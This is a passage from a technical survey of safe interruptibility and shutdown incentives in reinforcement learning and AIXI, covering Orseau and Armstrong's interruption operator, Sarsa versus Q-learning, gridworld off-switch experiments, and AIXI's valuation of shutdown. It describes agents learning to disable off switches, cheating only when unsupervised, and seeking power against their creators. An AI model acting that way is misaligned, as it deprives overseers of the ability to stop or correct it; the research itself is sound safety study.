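3. Draw one environment and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights. If the mentor's policy would beat the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

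With β = 0.95, the agent will not choose the right lever itself while the trap has a weight of at least 0.05, whereas AIXI pulls it as soon as the trap's weight falls below 0.5.

Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help. But it also has a safety guarantee. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

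1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the starting weight of μ_E. The proof uses the same kind of imaginary punishment as the dogmatic prior. As long as E hasn't happened, μ_E predicts exactly what the true environment does, so no evidence counts against it relative to the truth. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore probably stays among the environments the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

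A program must be able to recognise E within the computing limits that define the agent's class of environments, and the mentor must not cause E. The designers don't need to know how to describe E or recognise it when it happens.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 2^(−20) and describing E takes another 10 bits. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires 1 − β to be about one in 100 billion. Cohen and Hutter point out that an initial period under the mentor's control can greatly increase the weight of the true environment. If that weight rises to one half, 1 − β only needs to be about one in 200,000.

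This is in tension with their hope that the agent will clearly outperform human mentors. They argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could use them. But if the safety guarantee requires β = 0.999995, the agent might not rely on such patterns. The agent is also intractable except with very simple classes of environments, and its guarantees don't limit how long it takes to match the mentor.

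If the mentor is trustworthy, one could instead let an agent pursue reward and penalise it for departing from a Bayesian prediction of the mentor's behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint can fail in new situations. "Once this event has happened, maximise reward" is a simple hypothesis about the mentor, and data from before the event cannot rule it out. The prediction must therefore give this behaviour some probability, so the penalty for it is limited, however much data the predictor has seen. They propose predicting the mentor with a system that asks for help when it is uncertain, but this ideal system is also intractable, so they could not test it.

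### Asking for help without Bayesian inference

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace beliefs about environments with a measure of similarity. They assume that the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one, so an agent can ask for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. They also require the total probability of catastrophe to be close to the mentor's, because a low average per step is not enough. An agent with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe at each step has less than a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving a million steps.

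Applying what the agent learns to similar situations is not enough to prevent catastrophe. "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can do better. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help can both go to zero as its lifetime grows.

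Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to reward in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided counts as a loss for the rest of the agent's life. The agent's average loss per step still goes to zero. This removes the flaw in the asymptotic standard, but only for environments far simpler than AIXI's, and the agent is measured against the mentor instead of the best possible policy.

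The agent may also need to ask its mentor many questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. For processes with finitely many states, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can do better than its mentor and approach optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best action.

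## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safely interruptible?

An agent that asks a mentor for help decides when people get involved. But people also need to stop agents that haven't asked, and an agent that keeps learning may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box inside and a reward of 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the unrewarded step of walking outside, the expected reward for carrying a box drops from 1 to 0.5. Sorting now has the higher expected reward, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers chose the right rewards for the job, but the robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of it.

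In a worse case, the agent learns to disable its stop button. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say that installing such a button is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. They therefore consider it misleading that newspapers described Orseau and Armstrong's work as Google's "big red button" against dangerous AI.

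Deleting every episode in which someone interrupted the agent can fail as a remedy, because it can teach the agent to prefer a worse action. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a small example. The agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1/2 and a gamble with an average reward of 1/3. If the gamble succeeds, the reward is 2/3, and otherwise the agent ends up in a worse state. Suppose people interrupt the agent whenever it enters the worse state and then delete the episode. Only the successful gambles remain, so the agent values the gamble at 2/3 and starts to prefer it. People then have to interrupt the agent more often than before.

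### Interrupting the policy instead of the environment

Orseau and Armstrong's first move is to impose interruptions on the agent's policy, so that they are no longer events in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- A trigger, I, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history. It might be 1 if an operator has sent a stop signal or if sensors show that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
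- A probability, θ, limits how often the trigger takes effect. It can change over time.
- An interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the agent does when the trigger takes effect, such as standing still or going back inside.

The interruption operator, INT, combines these with any policy π:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h)) · π(a | h)

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I(h) and its base policy π otherwise. Suppose it rains, the operator has pressed the button, and θ is 0.9. The robot then goes inside with probability 0.9 and follows its base policy with probability 0.1. θ is part of the agent's design and is the probability that the agent obeys a pressed button, not the probability that someone presses it.

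This changes what the robot can learn from an interruption. In the original story, the robot's world was one in which going outside sometimes led to a shutdown. Under the new scheme, the world works exactly as it does in the uninterrupted task. The robot's history shows only that it went inside on some rainy days, as if it had decided to, so it contains no evidence that carrying boxes earns little reward.

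The scheme covers only interventions that replace the agent's action. If someone picks the robot up and carries it indoors, that is an event in the robot's environment, and the robot can still learn to avoid it.

### Judging the agent as if interruptions had ended

Changing the source of interruptions does not guarantee that the agent learns the right thing, so Orseau and Armstrong also judge the agent by how well its base policy would perform if nobody ever interrupted it again.

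Let INT(π) act in the true environment μ and produce a history h(t). From that point, let π continue without interruptions, and compare it with the best possible policy:

gap(t) = V*(μ, h(t)) − V(π, μ, h(t)), where INT(π) has produced h(t)

If this gap meets the strong or weak standard of asymptotic optimality in every environment of the class, π is, respectively, a strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal extension of INT(π). These definitions differ from the earlier standards only in that the interrupted agent generates the history.

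A base policy is strongly or weakly safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, some sequence of values for θ rises towards 1 and makes the base policy an extension of the corresponding kind. This includes foolish interruption policies, so the agent can keep learning its task even if the operators interrupt unwisely.

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, summarised the goal by saying that an agent that has been interrupted should act as though it will never be interrupted again. MIRI described this as part of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it.

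Today "interruptibility" often has a wider meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns only what the agent learns to do, so a robot could meet it and still have a button that is easy to break, as long as the robot doesn't learn to break it.

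The gap also depends on how well the agent acts from situations it would not have reached on its own. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose neural networks keep a running memory of what they have observed. When a pilot or a safety system takes over for a while, the memory continues to update during manoeuvres that the drone's policy didn't choose. The drones had a higher risk of collision after they regained control. Three new designs give the network information about the interruption, and the best of them had 74 per cent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network. These interruptions took place after training, whereas Orseau and Armstrong are concerned with agents that are still learning.

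### Why θ must stay below 1 and rise towards it

If operators always interrupt an agent in some situation, it may never learn what its other actions would have achieved there. The warehouse robot, for example, might never learn that carrying boxes in the rain works well. Its base policy could then stay wrong forever, so θ has to be below 1. But people want the button to work when they press it, so θ also has to approach 1.

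Both requirements can be met if the agent explores at random and neither its exploration nor its chance of escaping an interruption declines too quickly. Orseau and Armstrong consider agents that take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best. In one of their schedules, after n visits to a state,

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. With both constants equal to 1, the agent ignores one pressed button in ten at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. Even if operators press the button at every visit, the chance that the agent escapes the interruption and then explores is 1/√n · 1/√n = 1/n.

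As with the random bursts of Lattimore and Hutter's agent, the sum of these chances grows without limit, so the agent tries every action in that state infinitely often. If both ε and 1 − θ fell as 1/n instead, their product would be 1/n², and the agent would take, on average, fewer than two free exploratory actions there in its whole life.

The second schedule depends on the number of steps t instead of the number of visits, with ε = c/log(t) and θ = 1 − c′/log(t). It raises θ so slowly that, with c′ equal to 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of button presses after a million steps.

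### The best policy under interruption avoids the button

If the agent already knows the optimal policy for its task, the problem is solved. That policy is optimal from any history, including one full of interruptions, so the gap is always zero. Designers could therefore train an agent first and apply the interruption operator afterwards. But Orseau and Armstrong want to interrupt agents that are still learning, so it matters what the agent is learning to optimise.

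Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that the natural candidate, the policy that collects the most reward with the interruptions included, is not safely interruptible. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and values here are discounted sums of rewards without the factor (1 − γ).

- In state s1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and takes it to s2.
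- In state s2, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. An interruption, which happens here with probability θ, forces the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, the optimal policy always takes a and has a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose θ is at least 0.5. An agent that starts in s1 and takes a gets 1 immediately, at most 0.5 on average at the next step, and at most 1 at each step after that. Its value is therefore at most

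1 + 0.5 · 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

An agent that always takes b in s1 earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It never enters s2, so nobody interrupts it. This is the best policy when interruptions are included. As θ rises towards 1, the limit of 1.75 falls to 1.5, so more reliable interruptions make avoiding s2 more attractive.

The avoiding policy fails Orseau and Armstrong's test. If interruptions ended, the agent could get a value of 2 from s1, but its base policy gets 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so its average doesn't shrink either. The policy is therefore not even weakly safely interruptible. An agent can thus learn to avoid interruptions without making any mistake about its rewards, just by being good at maximising the reward it actually receives.

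### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for Markov decision processes. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate a little towards a target, which consists of the reward just received plus γ times an estimate for the next state s′:

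- Q-learning target: r + γ · (highest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa target: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The difference matters when an interruption determines the next action. In the two-state example, suppose the table already contains the correct values for the uninterrupted task. These are 2 for a and 1.9 for b in s1, and 2 for a and 1 for b in s2. The agent takes a in s1 and receives a reward of 1. An interruption then forces it to take b in s2.

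For Q-learning, the target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, so the estimate doesn't change and the agent still prefers a. Q-learning also updates its estimate for b in s2, because the agent took b there. This is harmless, since what it learns about b is true. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry in the table, but not the value it approaches.

For Sarsa, the target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. If θ is 0.9, the average target is about 1.55, which is below the estimate of 1.9 for b. Sarsa learns the value of its interrupted behaviour, so its estimate for a falls until b looks better. It ends up with the policy that stays in s1 and avoids s2.

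Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a one-line change and call the new version Safe Sarsa. The algorithm draws an action from the base policy and uses that action's value in the target, instead of the value of the action the agent takes next. The agent doesn't have to carry out the drawn action.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Target for a in s1 after the interruption | Result |
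|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 2 | Strongly safely interruptible |
| Sarsa | The one the agent actually takes | 1.5 | Not even weakly safely interruptible |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the base policy | 2, unless the draw is an exploratory b | Strongly safely interruptible |

The two positive results hold for finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its random exploration fades to zero, as in the schedules above. Its learning rate must also fall at a suitable pace. These assumptions exclude traps and most of the environments that AIXI considers.

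Orseau and Armstrong attribute the difference to Sarsa being on-policy and Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that Q-learning learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction isn't quite the right one. Safe Sarsa, which the paper calls Virtual Sarsa, still learns the value of its current policy, so the paper classifies it as on-policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. The difference depends on whether the target uses the action the policy would have chosen or the one the interruption substituted.

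The proof covers stop buttons and also rules that modify the agent's actions based on its whole policy. For example, a supervisor might test the policy in a simulation before allowing the agent to act. In all these cases, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still learn the policy that is optimal without modifications, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### The off-switch experiment

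*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the theory on agents that used small neural networks instead of tables. The agent has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid of cells, to reach a goal. The route goes through a narrow corridor, where people often need to turn the agent off so that it doesn't collide with workers.

When the agent enters a certain cell in the corridor, it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which keeps it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An agent that heads straight for the goal scores −100 in half its episodes and less than 50 in the rest, for an average below −25. But it can make a short detour to a button that disables the interruptions, after which it always reaches the goal.

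The experimenters also scored each agent with a performance function hidden from the agent. It counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the detour lowers the score instead of raising it. The experimenters acknowledge that this function is an imperfect version of Orseau and Armstrong's definition and would fail if the agent knew in advance whether an interruption was coming.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, did not. The detour to the button lowered A2C's hidden score by only about 4 points, but pressing it meant that people could no longer stop the agent.

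Rainbow's good result depended on how the experimenters set it up. When an interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", the algorithm had to record "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their program to make it do so. If Rainbow had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left in that cell leads nowhere, and so would have treated the interruption as part of the environment again. They also turned off a standard feature that learns from several consecutive rewards at once, because it makes the learning partly on-policy.

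Langlois and Everitt repeated the experiment on a smaller grid with 100 million training steps. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between leaving it alone and disabling it. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and keeps changes that increase the total reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods like this, which search directly for good policies, could easily be made safely interruptible.

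In another test from the 2017 suite, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking earns it a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. An algorithm that disregards changes to its actions will also disregard harmful changes, unless the designers make the random moves part of the environment.

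Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which the agent can work on a task in simulation or in reality. It earns more for exploiting a flaw in the task than for completing it honestly. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and stops the agent if the policy cheats in the simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to cheat in reality, and the supervisor stopped them. Ordinary Sarsa chose to cheat in the simulation, where nobody would stop it. The evolution strategy found the most profitable policy, which behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the first two algorithms arguably the best of the four, even though they earned the least, because their behavior reveals the flaw in the reward.

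### Several agents at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and often takes control to brake, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob never interrupts his own car, which learns that it reaches its destination faster if it follows Adam's car too closely, despite a small penalty. Adam's car still obeys him perfectly, but if he needs to slow down on a snowy road, he can't do it safely. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

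Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the cars may never settle on a stable pair of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of optimality. Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

1. For any triggers and interruption policies, there is a sequence of θ that rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
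2. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next update of the estimates do not depend on θ.

The second condition keeps each step of learning the same as it would be without interruptions, but it doesn't determine which behaviour the agents finally learn. If they could settle into several different patterns, frequent interruptions might still push them towards one by making some situations more common.

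Whether agents meet these conditions depends on what they can observe. Given enough exploration, Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees the actions of all the others and estimates a value for each combination of actions. Safe Sarsa does too, but ordinary Sarsa does not.

Agents that track only their own actions are not safely interruptible, even with Q-learning. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The second agent also currently prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. If the first agent chooses 0, it gets a reward only if the second is not interrupted and explores 0, which has a probability of (1 − θ) · ε/2, where θ is the probability of interruption. With ε = 0.1, that is 5 per cent without interruptions and 0.5 per cent if θ is 0.9. Because the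 first agent doesn't track the second's actions, its estimate of the value of choosing 0 depends on how often people interrupt the second agent.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal whenever any of them has been interrupted, and the agents then leave those steps out of their learning. Deleting interrupted episodes created a bias in the gamble example because people deleted whole episodes based on where the agent's action had led. In their method, an interruption depends on the situation before a move and not on its outcome, so dropping the step doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones.

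## Why is AIXI not safely interruptible, and would it resist interruption?

Orseau and Armstrong do not prove their judgement of AIXI. A proof takes only a few lines, but it concerns what AIXI learns and does not show whether AIXI would resist interruption.

### The missing proof

The following argument is not in Orseau and Armstrong's paper, but it uses only their definitions and Orseau's theorem that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal.

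A base policy π is weakly safely interruptible only if it passes the test for every trigger I and every interruption policy. These triggers include one that never fires, meaning I(h) = 0 for every history h.

1. With I(h) = 0, the interruption operator gives INT(π)(a | h) = 0 · π_INT(a | h) + 1 · π(a | h) = π(a | h). The interrupted policy is the base policy itself, whatever θ and the interruption policy are.
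2. The test measures the gap between π and the best possible policy along the history that INT(π) produces. This is now the history that π produces by itself.
3. The average of this gap has to go to zero in every environment of the class. That is the definition of weak asymptotic optimality.

Every weakly safely interruptible policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal under any universal prior, so it is not weakly safely interruptible. It isn't strongly safely interruptible either, because strong safe interruptibility implies weak safe interruptibility. This result holds even if the environment class contains only deterministic computable environments, the class Orseau and Armstrong use for universal agents.

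AIXI fails in the same way when the trigger fires only during the first hundred steps, so the problem isn't limited to a button that nobody presses. After step 100 AIXI is no longer interrupted, and Orseau's argument applies from whatever history the interruptions produced. There are only finitely many such histories, so a single environment can be designed to make the neglected lever the better one only after AIXI has stopped exploring in all of them.

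Continued interruptions could help AIXI. If it has settled on the left lever and the right one now yields more reward, an operator who forces one pull of the right lever gives AIXI evidence it would never have collected on its own. This doesn't make AIXI safely interruptible, because a policy must meet the definition even when the interruptions are unhelpful.

### What AIXI fails at

In the environment where it fails, AIXI earns a reward of 1/2 per step when it could earn 1, and it would still earn 1/2 if there were no interruption button. A policy that never moves fails Orseau and Armstrong's test for the same reason, since moving earns more reward in some environments, yet it never interferes with anyone who wants to stop it. Sarsa, by contrast, learns the uninterrupted task well in finite Markov decision processes, but it also learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

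Orseau and Armstrong credit Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They offer a universal agent that explores more than AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI fails their test for safe interruptibility, but this does not show that it would resist shutdown. Whether AIXI has a reason to resist depends on how the interruption reaches it.

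### When operators override AIXI's actions

If operators replace AIXI's action with another one and the history records the replacement, AIXI still plans to take the best action at each of its future turns. Its plan has no term for the possibility of someone else choosing. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as assuming its policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

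AIXI cannot learn from experience that this is wrong. Bayes' rule reweights each environment by the probability that environment gave to each percept, given the actions so far. The environments assign no probabilities to actions, so an action that AIXI did not choose is no evidence for or against any of them.

In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, suppose AIXI has already learned how both states work. It values action a in s1 at 2 and action b at 1.9, so it takes a and moves to s2, where operators override it nine times out of ten (θ = 0.9). On average it collects at most 1.55, although it could have had 1.8 by staying in s1. Even a thousand overrides don't change its estimates, because each one shows only that b in s2 gives no reward, which AIXI already knew.

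Q-learning ignores overrides for the same reason. Langlois and Everitt's proof relies on the fact that the rule for modifying actions does not appear in the equation that Q-learning solves. The rule does not appear in AIXI's recursion either. That recursion has the same form, but it uses the history instead of the state and the mixture instead of the true environment. Langlois and Everitt do not discuss AIXI, so this extension is an inference, and it covers only how AIXI plans. Q-learning must also keep trying every action to find the right values, which AIXI does not do.

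Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which an agent might work against its supervisors. It can steer towards situations where the supervisors have less control, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also adjust its choices, or the structure of its policy, so that they see no reason to step in. An agent that plans as if it will always choose its own actions has no incentive to do either.

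AIXI also has no incentive to protect the button. If it could earn an extra 0.001 reward by selling the cable that connects the button, it would cut the cable, because it plans as if the cable has no effect on its later actions.

This indifference depends on AIXI being wrong about its own future. An agent that took the overrides into account would stay in s1. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can use such false assumptions to blind agents to certain facts and make them easier to control.

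Very frequent overrides can still leave AIXI with a mistaken plan, as they can any learner, but they give it no reason to resist.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Some proposed variants of AIXI don't make this mistake about themselves. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's method to actions and percepts as a single sequence. Joint AIXI treats an override as evidence about the world, because hypotheses that predicted the imposed action gain weight.

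This can make learning harder. In the simplest environment that Wyeth and Hutter consider, each percept copies the last action. AIXI's mixture learns this for any sequence of actions, but they prove that joint AIXI's mixture fails to learn it for some sequence. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a sequence on which its mixture fails to learn by itself, but an interruption policy would add actions that joint AIXI did not choose.

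Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and predicts its own actions after that. In the two-state example, it would have taken b in s2 nine times out of ten. If it expects this to continue, it values a in s1 at no more than 1.55, finds b better, and stays in s1. It would therefore learn to avoid interruptions, as Sarsa does. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss interruption, so this too is an inference from how they describe the agent.

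Meulemans and colleagues also want agents to predict their own actions, because real agents are part of the world they act in. They regard AIXI's separation from its environment as a conceptual error and expect agents that lack this separation to cooperate better with each other. However, correcting the error could also remove AIXI's indifference to overrides.

### When the interruption comes through the world

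If the history records the action AIXI chose rather than the one that replaced it, AIXI is no longer indifferent. It then observes that choosing a in s2 usually brings nothing and learns to avoid s2. Langlois and Everitt note that one can treat overrides as part of the environment in this way only if they depend on what the agent would do in the current state. This is impossible if a supervisor reacts to the agent's whole policy.

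An interruption can also be physical, as when someone picks up the warehouse robot and carries it indoors. AIXI considers every computable rule about when people do this, so it can learn the rule and plan around it. Suppose each job takes one step, it rains on half the steps, and AIXI can see the weather before it chooses. It can then go out when it is dry and sort when it rains, earning 0.8 on average, more than the 0.6 from always sorting. If it could stop people from interfering, it would earn 1.

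With γ = 0.99, a plan that goes k steps without reward and then earns 1 on every step forever has a value of 0.99^k. This is higher than 0.8 for k up to about 22, so AIXI would take up to that many steps to disable the remote control that shuts it down. If the attempt takes five steps and AIXI loses only those steps by failing, a 21 per cent chance of success is enough for it to try.

AIXI may also seek interruptions. Suppose it is stuck in a corner where it earns a reward of 0.2 per step, and people carry any robot that blocks the door to the sorting bench, where it can earn 0.6. AIXI then has a reason to block the door. Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent this as well, because an agent that provokes interruptions is not doing its task.

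Wyeth and Hutter (2025) go further in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, saying that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it. The motive is easy to see in the warehouse example, where interruptions reduce AIXI's reward and it has a way to prevent them. How hard it would try to prevent them in a real environment depends on its prior and on what it has learned.

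### What being switched off is worth to AIXI

AIXI counts time in exchanges of actions and percepts. If people switch off a robot running AIXI in the evening and restart it in the morning, its next percept arrives in the morning, and it loses no discounted reward overnight. AIXI has a reason to avoid such a pause only if the system records zero rewards for the night or the robot restarts in a worse situation.

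A permanent shutdown is different because no further percept arrives. AIXI's mixture can represent this, because its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that gives reward 0 forever. This follows without special programming, because the value formula adds up only the rewards that arrive.

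Death has a value of 0, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will then never take an action that leads to certain death if some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever it can, because 0 is better than anything it could get by staying alive.

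This is unusual, because adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't affect what an agent does. In an example from "Value Under Ignorance", an agent chooses at each step between a cautious action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2, but the risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always being cautious has a value of 1, and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent is cautious. If we subtract 0.5 from both rewards, both policies have a value of 0.5. If we subtract 1, caution is worth 0 and risk is worth 1/3, so the agent takes the risk. All rewards are still at least 0, but the agent now loses less by dying.

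Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Such an agent would also fail to do its task if it could get people to switch it off.

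No single shift of the rewards makes AIXI indifferent to permanent shutdown. Suppose designers subtract 0.5 from every reward. If AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 per step before the subtraction, staying on is worth 0.3 per step and it avoids shutdown. If it expects only 0.3, staying on is worth −0.2 and it seeks shutdown. To make it indifferent in both cases, designers would have to base the reward for each shutdown on the rewards AIXI expected from staying on. Armstrong proposed "compensatory rewards" in 2015 to remove the bias from a single interruption.

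### Surviving makes AIXI less worried about shutdown

AIXI can never observe its own death, which affects what it learns about danger. For every risky environment, Martin and colleagues consider a safe twin that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, the twin gains weight relative to the risky environment. If the chance of death is 0.1 per step and AIXI starts by weighting the two equally, the risky environment has about 1 per cent of their combined weight after AIXI survives 44 steps. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the danger on the path it follows goes to zero, even if the true danger remains at 0.1.

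Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if it believes that jumping off a cliff is fatal, it never jumps, so it never sees evidence that would change that belief.

If operators switch agents off at random, an AIXI that has long survived has little reason to disable the switch, because it no longer expects anyone to use it. But if AIXI believes that the operators would switch it off for entering a certain room, it can keep this belief indefinitely by staying out. The threat then continues both to deter AIXI from entering and to give it a reason to disable the switch, if there is enough reward in the room.

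### Does missing probability really mean death?

In "Value Under Ignorance", Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of death. No algorithm can identify and remove all the programs that stop making predictions, and a program may stop without representing any danger to the agent.

They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case. A more common alternative, which comes from Solomonoff, ignores programs that have fallen silent and rescales the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1. In the example with the cautious and the risky action, these approaches give different answers:

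| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of caution | Value of risk | Can subtracting a constant from all rewards change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | No |
| Rescaled predictions | 1 | 2 | No |

The worst case gives the risky action a value of 4/3 because the lowest reward in this example is 1, so the agent assumes it will receive at least that much at every step. If the lowest possible reward is 0, as in the usual definition of AIXI, the worst case is no reward at all, and the agent values every policy exactly as it would if the missing probability meant death. But with rewards between −1 and 0, the worst case is −1 forever, so the agent would have no reason to seek the missing probability, and Martin and colleagues' safety mechanism would not work.

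Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Their proposal also does not change how AIXI values many shutdowns, because AIXI's mixture includes programs that explicitly model shutdown as a long series of zero rewards. Those programs have no missing probability, so all three approaches treat them the same way.

### Priors that make AIXI defend or obey the button

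Under the dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter, AIXI's behaviour need not follow from what it expects to gain or lose from an interruption. The prior makes AIXI follow a particular policy as long as AIXI expects more than a small reward ε from it, and that policy can include instructions about an interruption button.

Suppose the policy is "disable the button at the first opportunity, then do the job". AIXI will disable the button even if the operators only override its actions, which would normally leave it indifferent. It has no evidence that the button is harmful, but it assigns 99 per cent probability (for ε = 0.01) to the claim that it would lose all future reward by leaving the button alone. It cannot find out that this claim is false as long as it follows the policy.

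The policy could also be "stop and wait whenever the red light is on, and otherwise do the job". AIXI then obeys even if the interruption is a physical event that it could prevent and preventing it would double its reward, because it expects at most 0.0099 from disobeying.

The guarantee of obedience is weakest for long shutdowns. Suppose AIXI expects no reward while it waits and 0.5 per step afterwards, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The expected value of waiting stays above ε only if the pause lasts at most 389 steps. For longer pauses, the theorem no longer guarantees that AIXI obeys. Lowering ε to one in a million raises the limit to about 1,300 steps. The designers also have to write the obedient policy themselves, including what to do in every situation they want it to cover, so AIXI's own ability to plan contributes little.

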